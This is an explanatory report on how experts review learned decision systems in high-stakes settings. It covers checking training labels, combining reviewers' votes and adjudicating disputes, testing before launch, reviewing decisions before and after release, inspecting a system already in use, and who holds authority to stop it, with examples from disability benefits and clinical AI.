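# Expert review and inspection of AI systems that make high-stakes decisions

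## What do experts review, and at what points?

A learned decision system is software that uses patterns learned from past examples to make or recommend decisions. Some hospitals use one to warn that a patient is about to deteriorate, and some employers use one to score job applicants. Nobody wrote down the rules this software follows, so people can't check it by reading them. One substitute is expert review, in which people with relevant training, such as doctors or claims examiners, check the examples a system learns from or the decisions it produces. When several experts judge the same material under a fixed procedure, they form an expert panel.

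Suppose a government agency pays disability benefits to people who cannot work. It has 100,000 closed claims, each with an application form, medical records, a work history and a human examiner's decision to allow or deny the claim. The agency trains software on these files and lets it decide new claims. Each file's old decision is its label, the answer the software learns to reproduce. Experts can review the files, the test results before launch, each new decision before it takes effect, and a sample of decisions afterwards.

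The invented agency automates more than the real one it most resembles, the US Social Security Administration (SSA). According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), SSA used AI to pick out applications for faster handling, organise medical evidence for examiners and find inconsistencies in draft rulings. These uses all support human decisions. But the temptation to automate more is easy to understand, because SSA receives about 2.2 million disability claims a year and the wait for a first decision grew from 110 days in 2017 to 231 days in August 2024.

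### The past files

Before the system is built, experts can read the old claims and check whether the labels are right. They will find errors, such as a denial based on another person's X-ray or an allowance that the rules forbade. They will also find many files on which competent people differ. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that grant rates among the SSA judges who hear appeals long ranged from 10% to 90%, a spread that SSA has since narrowed but not eliminated. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) used similar differences among the examiners who make the earlier decisions to estimate that 23% of applicants were on the margin, meaning that a lenient examiner would have allowed the claim and a strict one would have denied it. The labels on these applicants' claims therefore depend partly on which examiner handled them.

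A label can also accurately record the wrong thing. The agency wants to find people who cannot work, but its files record who received an allowance. A claimant who never returned a form is labeled "deny," just like one who was fit for work. De-Arteaga and Jeanselme (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, studied a related problem at a hotline that screens reports of child maltreatment. The labels there were later outcomes, which did not fully capture the risk in some cases that the experts had treated as high-risk. To address this, they trained the model on the experts' decisions wherever the experts seemed consistent with one another, and on the recorded outcomes elsewhere.

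In *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) distinguish expert feedback on particular examples from feedback on the whole domain, such as a rule that everyone under 18 should get a negative answer. Engineers then have to translate the feedback into a change to the data, the training objective or the model itself, and it is often unclear how. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues also mention that an expert's most valuable advice may be that no model suits the job.

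Even a careful reading of all 100,000 files can miss problems. Reviewers cannot correct files that are not in the dataset, and the National Academy of Social Insurance warns that people with disabilities are few in many datasets and often not identified as disabled in them. Correct labels also do not determine which patterns the software will learn. It might learn that thin medical files usually end in denial. Even if that was true of past cases, it would be a bad reason to refuse someone whose file is thin because they had no health insurance.

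### Test results before launch

To find out what the software has learned, the agency keeps, say, 2,000 files out of the training data, runs the finished system on them and compares its answers with a reference standard, meaning the answers the checkers treat as correct. The old decisions are the easiest reference standard to obtain, but a poor one, because a system that has learned the old examiners' habits will score well for repeating them. A better procedure has a panel judge the 2,000 claims afresh, without seeing the old decisions or the system's answers. When panel members disagree, they settle the matter by discussion or call in another reviewer, a step known as adjudication.

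A test of this kind can expose errors that no single file would reveal, such as a tendency to refuse younger applicants with psychiatric conditions. But because it uses only old files, it cannot measure drift, which is a change in cases, practice or software that alters a system's performance after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the usual causes in medicine as different patients, new clinical practices, new equipment and new patterns of disease. In a benefits system, the incoming cases may change when clinics adopt new record software and start to send scanned pages instead of typed notes. The right answer can also change for similar cases. If the agency revises its rules on past work, a file that earned an allowance last year may call for a denial today. And if the supplier installs a new version of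 the decision software, the old test results apply to a version the agency no longer uses.

Most clinical AI models lose a substantial part of their effectiveness within years of deployment, according to studies cited in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026). *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study in which researchers built five models to predict the risk of heart surgery from British records from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence that performance worsened over time.

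### Each decision before release

In review before release, an expert checks a decision before it takes effect. If the agency's software recommended a denial, for example, an examiner would read the file before any letter went out. This check is the most attractive of the four because it can spare the individual claimant a wrong decision, but it also takes the most work.

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a very large program to review decisions made by people. State offices decide disability claims, and federal law requires SSA to review at least half of their approvals before they take effect. In fiscal year 2024, according to SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, reviewers checked 354,496 approvals of new claims, 51.3% of the total. They returned 4.1% of those to the state offices for correction, and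 SSA projected that 1.6%, or 5,707 cases, would become denials. The reviews had a direct cost of about $60 million, or roughly $170 a case.

SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) explains that a predictive model steers reviewers towards the decisions most likely to be incorrect, so 4.1% should not be read as the error rate of all approvals. The law requires reviews of approvals, but SSA's targeted reviews of denials are discretionary, so a reviewer is much less likely to notice when a state office wrongly refuses someone. The programme's headline result, about $12 in federal savings for each dollar of cost, reflects the same focus, since it counts benefits that the government avoids paying. An agency that used this design to review its software's decisions would catch undeserved payments but miss most undeserved refusals.

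SSA's reviewers can stop a decision. Under SSA's *Quality Review Process* (2026), a reviewer who finds a deficiency either corrects the claim or sends it back with an explanation of what must change, and reviews the full record again when the claim returns. Other reviewers can only report that a decision was wrong, and somebody else chooses whether to act.

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts human involvement in a decision as meaningful only if a person can change the outcome before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot checks do not qualify, because they leave decisions about some people unchecked. Helping to design the system does not qualify either.

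A reviewer's power to stop a decision does little good if the reviewer doesn't examine the case. Most employers using automated recruitment tools told the regulator that their managers made the real choices, but the evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggested otherwise. In one case, a manager was trained to review every candidate's score but concentrated on those the software had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. For the benefits agency, this means that a click on "approve" is very little evidence that anybody read the file. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, is covered more fully later.

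### A sample of decisions afterwards

A reviewer who sees one claim at a time will also struggle to notice that the software refuses back-pain claims twice as often as it did in spring. Retrospective review, in which an expert checks decisions after they have taken effect, is better for finding such changes. Each month the agency might draw an audit sample of 300 of its 20,000 decisions for the panel. The panel can compare the sample with earlier months to detect drift, with far less work than reading every decision.

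Some failures come to light only when experts review records of a system's use. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, describe a standard record of each use of a medical AI system, including the inputs, the software version, the output and, where possible, what happened to the patient. They tried it in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, where a model called BEACON warns staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Clinicians had noticed a burst of alarms just after admission. The records confirmed it (16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour), and the unit stopped sending those alerts to physicians. The records also showed the opposite failure, which clinicians had not been able to see. The longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, the lower BEACON's estimate of risk fell, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.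 A falling score sets off no alarm, so staff at the bedside had nothing to notice. Similarly, an error in the benefits system can go unnoticed when a wrongly refused claimant never appeals.

By the time the panel meets, the decision has already taken effect, and a claimant may have missed months of rent. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, say more generally that an outside audit after deployment can delay repairs while harm spreads. They add that outsiders tend not to trust audits that an organisation carries out on itself, which is a problem for an agency whose own staff pick the sample and read it. The agency can reduce the harm from late review by giving the panel authority to reopen old claims or suspend the software, since otherwise the panel can only report what it finds.

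### Errors, disagreements and kappa

At all four points, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and a reviewer who would have decided a case differently has not necessarily found one. SSA's *Substitution of Judgment (SOJ) in the Quality Review Process* (2025) gives the example of two medical consultants who read the same complete file. The first concludes that the claimant can lift 20 pounds occasionally and 10 pounds frequently, which leads to an allowance. The second, who is reviewing the case, concludes that the claimant can lift 50 pounds occasionally and 25 pounds frequently, which leads to a denial. The allowance stands unless the second consultant can point to evidence that the first overlooked or a policy that the first misapplied. An error contradicts the evidence or breaks a rule, such as when someone misread a test result or the records belong to another person. SSA has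 a separate category for files with too little evidence to support any decision. Newsroom America reported that in September 2026 SSA began letting reviewers complete their own medical assessments for some of these files.

SSA's rule makes sense for human examiners because their leanings differ and partly cancel out, but it suits software less well. If the benefits software always takes the stricter of two defensible readings, a reviewer following the rule would find no error in any decision, and thousands of marginal claimants would still lose their claims. Only a comparison across many cases would reveal this bias.

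Two rates describe how accurately reviewers catch errors. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that a reviewer notices. The false-flag rate is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly marks as errors. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a reviewer notices 30 of them but also flags 48 of the 960 correct ones. The detection rate is 75% and the false-flag rate is only 5%, but 48 of the reviewer's 78 flags are mistaken. SSA's figures also suggest some caution about flags. Of the 5,707 approvals that its reviews were to turn into denials in 2024, SSA expected only about 3,100 to remain denials after all appeals. Some of the others may have succeeded on new evidence, so the difference is not due to reviewer error alone.

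In practice nobody knows which 40 decisions are wrong, so agencies often check whether two reviewers agree instead. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which both reach the same verdict. It can also be used to compare a reviewer with the system. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 decisions by the benefits system. Both accept 90, both reject 2, and each alone rejects 4 of the remaining 8. Their agreement rate is 92%.

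That figure flatters them. Each reviewer accepts 94 decisions and rejects 6. If they handed out verdicts in those proportions at random, without opening a file, both would accept 0.94 × 0.94, or 88.36%, of the time, and both would reject 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.36%, of the time. Chance alone would thus produce agreement of 88.72%. Kappa subtracts this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

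A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these reviewers are a little over a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Had they accepted 46 decisions together, rejected 46 together and split on the same 8, the agreement rate would still be 92%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.84. Kappa is low in the first case because the reviewers accepted most of the decisions, which does not prove that they are careless. However, the 92% is weak evidence that they can recognise a bad decision, because of the 10 decisions that at least one reviewer rejected, both rejected only 2.

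## How can experts filter and correct training data?

When two reviewers disagree about an old claim, the benefits agency still has to put one label on the file, and the software will learn from that label. The usual remedy starts with having several experts label each case without seeing one another's answers, because a junior examiner who knows what a senior colleague decided may repeat it.

Reviewers who label the same data independently often disagree, even on narrow questions. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a surgeon, a surgical resident and a medical graduate student judged from 1,018 photographs whether patients had cleared their bowels well enough for a procedure. They had a written guideline and only three possible answers, but all three reviewers agreed on 47.2% of the images.

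### Combining the votes

A majority vote settled nearly all the other images. Voting works well when people make unrelated mistakes. If three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time.

However, a majority vote counts a careless expert as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. This sounds impossible, but the pattern of agreement between reviewers carries the information. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl label the same few thousand claims, half of which deserve an allowance. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each of them is equally accurate on good and bad claims. Two reviewers agree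 when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are p and q:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or equivalently 2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Ana agrees with Ben on 63.5% of claims and with Carl on the same share, while Ben and Carl agree with each other on 54.5%. The left-hand side of the second equation is then 0.27 for each of Ana's pairs and 0.09 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by Ben and Carl's gives (2p − 1)² = 0.81 for Ana. If she does better than a coin toss, she is right 95% of the time. The same method gives 65% each for Ben and Carl.

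Suppose Ana would allow a claim and the other two would deny it. The probability that the claim is good and receives these three votes is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.0582, and the probability that it is bad and receives them is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.0106. The claim therefore has about an 85% chance of being good, so Ana's vote should prevail over the majority.

The full Dawid–Skene model gives each reviewer a separate error rate for each possible correct answer. This is useful when, for example, an examiner almost never allows a bad claim but refuses many good ones, because an "allow" from that examiner is much stronger evidence than a "deny." The software typically starts with the majority votes, uses them to estimate each reviewer's error rates, revises the labels based on those rates, and repeats until the estimates stabilize.

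*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods on 12 simulated reviewers, five good, five mediocre and two worse than chance. Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. A cruder scheme, which raised reviewers' weights when they agreed with the consensus, helped little because both the good and the mediocre reviewers eventually reached the maximum weight. The test favoured Dawid–Skene, though, because the simulated reviewers made independent errors, as the model assumes.

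Real reviewers may have learned the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Carl trained in the same office and agree on 95% of claims, while Ana agrees with each of them on 70%. The equation above gives an accuracy of 97% for Ben and Carl and 71% for Ana. But the same agreement rates would arise if Ana were right every time and her colleagues shared a mistaken view of back pain. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish these cases, so the model would overrule Ana with high confidence even if she were the only one who was right.

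The model also assumes that every case has a single right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two datasets with more than 100 raters each and found that its labels diverged from the spread of the raters' opinions. This divergence is a problem when the rules allow two readings, but not when the dissenters misread an X-ray.

### Adjudication

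Unlike any weighting scheme, adjudication can recover a detail that all the experts overlooked, because it makes people look again. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured the difference for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that doctors grade from photographs of the back of the eye. Three ophthalmologists each caught about 75% of the images with moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote caught 83.8%, close to the 85% expected if their errors were independent.

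Three retina specialists set the reference standard for these figures by grading the same images independently and then discussing every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Their majority vote before the discussion had missed 25 of the 210 images that they finally graded as moderate or worse. When a specialist examined why the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus, the most common reason was an overlooked microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36% of differences). Dust specks and other image artifacts accounted for another 20%. The discussions also showed that parts of the grading scale were ambiguous, and many of the early disagreements disappeared once the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries between grades.

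Krause and colleagues had no independent test of whether the consensus was right, and another trio might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. But the adjudicated grades were clearly useful for engineering. The team had more than 1.6 million images with ordinary labels and could adjudicate only 3,737 more (0.22% of that number). They trained the model on the ordinary labels and used the adjudicated images to choose between versions of it. On a separate set of adjudicated images, the new model's AUC for moderate or worse disease (the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one) was 0.986, up from 0.942 for an earlier model. Adjudication does not explain all of this improvement, because the new model also had more and sharper training images and a newer design.

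Another of their results better isolates the value of good labels. When the engineers increased the image resolution, the model's AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus grades, but only slightly measured against the majority vote. A team with only majority-vote labels might have concluded that higher resolution was not worth the effort.

More recent work gives less reason to treat an adjudicator's verdict as final. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. They then sent adjudicators 834 passages, almost all of which had either divided the first annotators or contained an error that an AI model had flagged and they had not. In 70% of comparisons, a first annotator had accepted a passage that a medical adjudicator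 judged to be wrong. The figure would be far lower for ordinary passages, since most of these were chosen because they were suspicious, but it shows that one careful reading misses many errors.

Two medical adjudicators read 114 of the passages. Both found an error in 90, both accepted 2, and they split on 22. They agreed 81% of the time, but scored only 0.05 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, so there was little sign that they could agree on which suspicious passages were fine. So if the agency sends a disputed claim to one senior examiner, it gets one more opinion, which may be better informed.

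### Suspect labels

Having experts read every file several times would also be expensive, so software can search for labels that look wrong and send only those to experts. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) did this for MedCalc-Bench, a public set of about 11,000 questions that ask an AI model to compute a medical score from a patient's notes. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract facts from the notes, then used scripts to compute scores from those facts. Some of the answers were plainly wrong. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted part of a coma score twice.

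Ye and colleagues ran a newer AI model five times on each question, without showing it the old label, and generally accepted a new label if at least four runs agreed. By this measure, at least 27% of the 1,047 labels in the test portion were probably wrong or had no computable answer. Three physicians then divided up 50 of the cases with the largest conflicts and worked out the scores themselves. The new label matched the physician's answer in 37 cases and the old label in 10. These counts don't describe the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately picked the worst conflicts. Also, only one physician saw each case.

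The researchers also tested whether the corrections mattered for training. They trained two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Accuracy on the 50 physician-labeled cases rose from 28% to 38.4% with the old labels and to 51.9% with the new ones. On related medical tests, the advantage shrank to about one point. The physicians' 50 answers were not in the training data, but they gave the researchers a reason to trust several thousand corrections made by software.

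This division of labour saves a great deal of expert time, but it can miss shared errors. The five runs came from the same model, so they could all misread a scoring rule in the same way. If the old label contained the same mistake, there would be no conflict and no physician would check it. *DermArtifactDB*, a dataset that records hairs, rulers and other artifacts in skin images, has a similar weakness because it accepted a label whenever two models agreed and sent the conflicts to a dermatologist and a computer-vision researcher.

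Checking a random sample of labels can catch errors that nobody suspects. For *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, two pathologists re-read 1,555 randomly chosen tissue images, and their agreement with the original labels had a kappa of 0.82. The errors they found clustered in a few tissue types, so experts can check those types next. Experts should not see earlier decisions about the cases they check. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, two ophthalmologists graded disputed retinal images without seeing the software's answer or the earlier human one, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

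### Whole variables

A record with the right label can still mislead the software if one of its other entries does not mean what it seems to. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to expose such problems without anyone reading individual records. The study used records of 24,508 intensive-care patients, with 17 variables for each, to predict who would die in hospital. An algorithm reduced the records to 126 short rules, each of which picked out a group of patients, such as elderly people with low blood pressure and a low coma score. Fifteen clinicians rated whether each group's risk of death was above or below average, without seeing the real death rate. This took them 41 minutes each on average, or about ten hours in total.

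The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and again by the actual death rates, then investigated the rules where the two rankings differed most. One of these involved the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Patients with very low scores died less often than the clinicians expected because the database gave the lowest possible score to patients on breathing tubes, whose responsiveness nobody could assess. Of the patients with tubes, 19% died, compared with 28% of those who had low scores and no tube.

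The other problem was a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that distorts the link between a variable and the outcome. Clinicians regard a high blood-oxygen ratio as a good sign, but some groups with high ratios in the data had surprisingly many deaths. The dataset used an average value for the 54% of patients whose ratio was missing. Almost all of these patients had no breathing tube, while about 60% of those with a real measurement had one. The algorithm was therefore using the ratio as a proxy for having a tube. Among patients with high ratios, 13% of those with tubes died, compared with 4.6% of those without.

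Examiners at the benefits agency might similarly be puzzled by a rule under which claimants with no doctor's visits usually win, and then discover that clerks enter a zero for visits when the medical records are late.

Gennatas and colleagues also built models without the most disputed rules. These models performed better on later patients and on a recoded version of the old records, and they needed data from about 400 patients, rather than about 800, to reach their best performance. But removing the rules worsened performance on held-out records from the original database, so an ordinary test before launch would have given the team reason to ignore the clinicians. Removing too many rules worsened performance on every dataset, and all the patients came from one hospital, so it remains unclear how far to trust clinicians elsewhere.

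Once experts have found a bad variable, engineers can delete it, recode it or add the missing information, and these repairs can change the system's decisions. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a running record of who gave advice, what they had seen, which changes the engineers considered and how the chosen change affected performance. A later reviewer can use this record to check whether the agency fixed the problem with the zeros or only noted it.

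### Data too large to read

Some datasets are so large that experts cannot read even the suspicious parts in full. They can still set the standard by labeling a sample, which engineers use to train a classifier to sort the rest. Suppose the agency has 5 million old case notes and wants to remove those that are too garbled to learn from. Experts mark 2,000 notes as usable or unusable, and engineers train a classifier on their answers. It keeps 4 million notes and rejects 1 million. The experts then read 300 random notes from each group. If they find 6 unusable notes among those kept and 30 usable notes among those rejected, the classifier has kept roughly 80,000 unusable notes and rejected roughly 100,000 usable ones. The engineers add the experts' corrections to the training sample and retrain the classifier. Checking the rejected notes matters most if the agency fears losing notes about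 unusual claimants, because nobody will otherwise see them again.

Experts can get more from each label by concentrating on borderline cases. According to the blogger joejoe1313's (2025) summary of Google research, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The larger of the two models then agreed with experts 55% to 65% more than before. Both the labelers and the cases they labeled changed, so it is hard to say how much the focus on borderline cases contributed.

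In practice, experts often have a much smaller role. In *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*, Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) reduced 627 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly web text to 25 billion that looked medical. They trained a classifier on 60,000 documents, labeled by whether they came from a trusted medical source or a general one. A large language model then scored the 11.5 million remaining texts for relevance, precision and safety, and three clinicians checked 60 of them. The model's scores tracked the clinicians' well on relevance and less clearly on safety, and it failed to flag a small number of texts that another rater had marked as unsafe. A sample of 60 can reveal a common fault, but if one text in a thousand contained dangerous advice, the sample would have only about a 6% chance of including any.

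*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) describes a medical dataset for which large language models set the standard and small classifiers learned to imitate them at a tenth of the cost or less. People had more influence over the training data for Apertus, a language model built on the Swiss supercomputer Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that volunteers labeled a representative subset, the team used their labels to choose between several classifiers, and the chosen one labeled the complete dataset.

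A classifier also repeats its mistakes far more consistently than a tired human would. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes programs that labeled large collections of X-rays by searching the radiologists' written reports. The programs were unreliable with phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia" and "cannot exclude effusion," and models trained on the labels tend to learn the errors.

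Stricter filtering does not necessarily help. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) scored medical web pages for quality and tested training on only the highest-scoring ones. This worked worse than the baseline, probably because those pages were too similar. A fairly lenient cutoff gave the best results.

### Shared errors and contested cases

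Another way to clean a dataset is to trust the labels on which experts are consistent and discard or replace the others, much as De-Arteaga and Jeanselme did in their child-maltreatment study. This is sensible if the consistency comes from knowledge, but experts can also be consistent because they share a mistake. The clinicians in the intensive-care study overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients in otherwise fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea and bilirubin. A team that always sided with the clinicians would have replaced correct patterns in the data with a shared prejudice about age.

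Discarding contested cases causes a different problem, because experts disagree more on some kinds of cases than others. Krause and colleagues found more disagreement about eyes with disease that needed a referral. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, experts were unanimous on only about half of the video clips. They disagreed most on clips that showed a few separate bright streaks, a finding between a clear lung and one full of merged streaks. A dataset of only unanimous clips would be about half the size and would have too few of the cases on which a doctor might want help.

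The same filter can remove a larger share of some groups than of others. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claimants have a rare illness, and examiners disagree about 40% of their files but only 10% of everyone else's. If the agency keeps only the agreed files, 30 of the 50 remain, and their share of the data falls from 5% to 3.4%. Those 30 are also the clearest examples, so the software learns little about difficult cases of the illness.

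The agency can instead keep the contested files and record how the experts split. The review *Data annotation and its evaluation in artificial intelligence-based anatomy recognition* describes training methods that use experts' disagreement as information and assign probabilities to the possible answers. If three of five examiners would allow a claim, the agency could label it "60% allow." The software might then learn to give low confidence scores to similar claims, which the agency could send to a person.

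### Accurate labels for the wrong target

All these methods assume that the label measures the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where the label measured the wrong thing. American health systems used commercial software to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programme was meant for those with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the software to predict each patient's medical spending in the following year. Spending was a convenient choice because insurers record it in detail and sicker people usually cost more.

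However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, software that accurately predicted spending still underestimated the needs of Black patients. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the software had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

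The researchers found the problem only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. An expert who compared the labels with the bills would have found nothing to correct. Testing the scores against actual spending would not have revealed the problem either. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the software was not underestimating either group's costs by much.

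They then trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when the label was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model. The chronic-condition label is also imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer recorded conditions, but it is much closer to what the programme was for.

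Doctors had a chance to correct the software's choices when they received information about patients with above-average scores and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have produced 26.9%. The doctors' review of individual patients undid little of the harm that a different label could have prevented.

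## How does a panel inspect a system already in use?

In an inspection, a panel judges many past decisions against a written standard and looks for recurring faults. The doctors in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, by contrast, considered patients one at a time and did little to correct the software's choices. Suppose the benefits agency wants to inspect its claims software, which decides 20,000 claims a month.

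### From a definition to a verdict

The agency should start by writing down which decisions it would find unacceptable, because it will be tempted to excuse bad results once it has seen them. The list should include individual errors, such as a refusal that ignores a medical report. It should also include some patterns that no reviewer could call an error in a single file, such as always taking the stricter of two defensible readings. Experienced examiners can draft the list, but the agency's leadership has to approve it, since it determines how much harm the agency will tolerate. The same document should state what error rate will lead to restrictions or a shutdown.

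The engineers then need a log that preserves each file as it was when the software processed it. Claimants keep sending evidence, and a reviewer who reads the current file may blame the software for missing a report that arrived a week after the decision. The log should also record the software version, the output and anything an examiner changed. The panel needs direct access to the log, because a team that chooses which records to hand over can leave out its mistakes.

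Someone independent of the software's developers selects the cases for the panel to review. A random sample lets the agency estimate the overall error rate, while reviewing a sample of high-risk decisions uncovers more errors per hour. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends using both, but the agency has to count the results separately. If 200 random decisions contain 6 errors and 100 high-risk ones contain 14, the best estimate of the error rate is 3%, and pooling the two samples would wrongly give 6.7%. The number of cases the panel needs depends mostly on how rare the errors are.

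The agency can also rerun a fixed set of old claims with agreed answers whenever the supplier updates the software. A change in the results would show that the software now behaves differently. Experts still have to read new claims because the fixed set doesn't include them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* makes the same point about AI models that grade clinical software.

Two examiners judge each claim separately and, as in the test before launch, without seeing the software's decision. Whoever prepares the files must remove the decision letter and any appeal form, since only refused claimants appeal. Each examiner records a verdict and a reason before anyone reveals the software's answer. Disagreements go to adjudication. "Either answer is acceptable" must be a possible verdict, or the panel will count it as an error when the software chooses one of two readings that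 the rules allow. Even adjudicated verdicts contain some errors, so the result is an estimate.

The panel then grades how serious each error is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes a template for hospitals that rates problems by their scale, persistence and clinical impact. By these criteria, a small error repeated many times, such as printing the wrong appeal deadline in 4,000 letters, can rank as more serious than a single badly mistaken refusal.

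To find the cause, staff use the template to consider drift, data that do not match the model's expected input, an interface that is easy to misuse, gaps in the training data, and overworked or poorly trained staff. Suppose that 9 of the 12 wrong refusals the panel found involve scanned pages. Engineers can type out those pages and rerun the claims. If the software now allows them, it was failing to read the scans, and the agency would waste money by retraining it on more old decisions.

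The agency needs a safe way to process claims during the repair. It could send every claim with scanned pages to an examiner and let the software continue with the rest. If nobody can find the cause, or nobody can tell which kinds of claims are affected, the agency should withdraw the software. After a repair, the panel inspects a new sample, because the repair may have caused other errors. The agency also uses the log to find and reopen claims that the fault may have affected.

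### Who can stop the system?

The people who find a fault in an AI system often can't fix it. A hospital usually buys its AI tools, so it can stop using a model, but only the maker can change it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) gives developers the job of tracking drift and stability, and the organisations that adopt a product the job of checking whether people use it safely. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) recommends that makers and users agree on these duties explicitly when they arrange the purchase. This seems wise, because a hospital that needs the maker's records after an accident is in a poor position to negotiate.

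At the benefits agency, the panel should control the sample and the verdicts, the supplier should make repairs, and a named official should decide whether to withdraw the software permanently. The panel also needs the power to suspend the software when errors exceed the agreed rate. Otherwise, the decision to suspend it falls to an official who may have promised savings from automation.

Many hospitals have had much looser arrangements. Staff interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) mostly described ad hoc checks, and one recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything." The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, reports that some organisations now make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model, but that most health systems lack the staff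 or money for comprehensive monitoring.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK professional body for radiologists and clinical oncologists, tells hospital departments to name one person responsible for monitoring AI imaging devices, who reports regularly to the clinical director (*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, March 2026). Manufacturers have a separate legal duty to monitor their products.

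The department first lists its AI tools with their software versions and installation dates. UK regulations have required this list since October 2024 for software that helps to interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. Staff then monitor whether people use each tool as intended, whether it processes all the relevant images promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The college prefers that staff check accuracy against pathology results or the patient's final outcome, but it accepts a radiologist's report or a follow-up scan.

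The guidance includes a protocol for software that looks for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The software first runs in shadow mode, where clinicians cannot see its results. Auditors compare its findings with the radiologists' reports, and an expert radiologist ideally settles any differences. The auditors also calculate what share of all confirmed cases the software caught but the radiologists missed. Once clinicians can see the results, the auditors repeat the comparison and check whether emergency doctors now recognise more collapsed lungs before the radiologist's report arrives.

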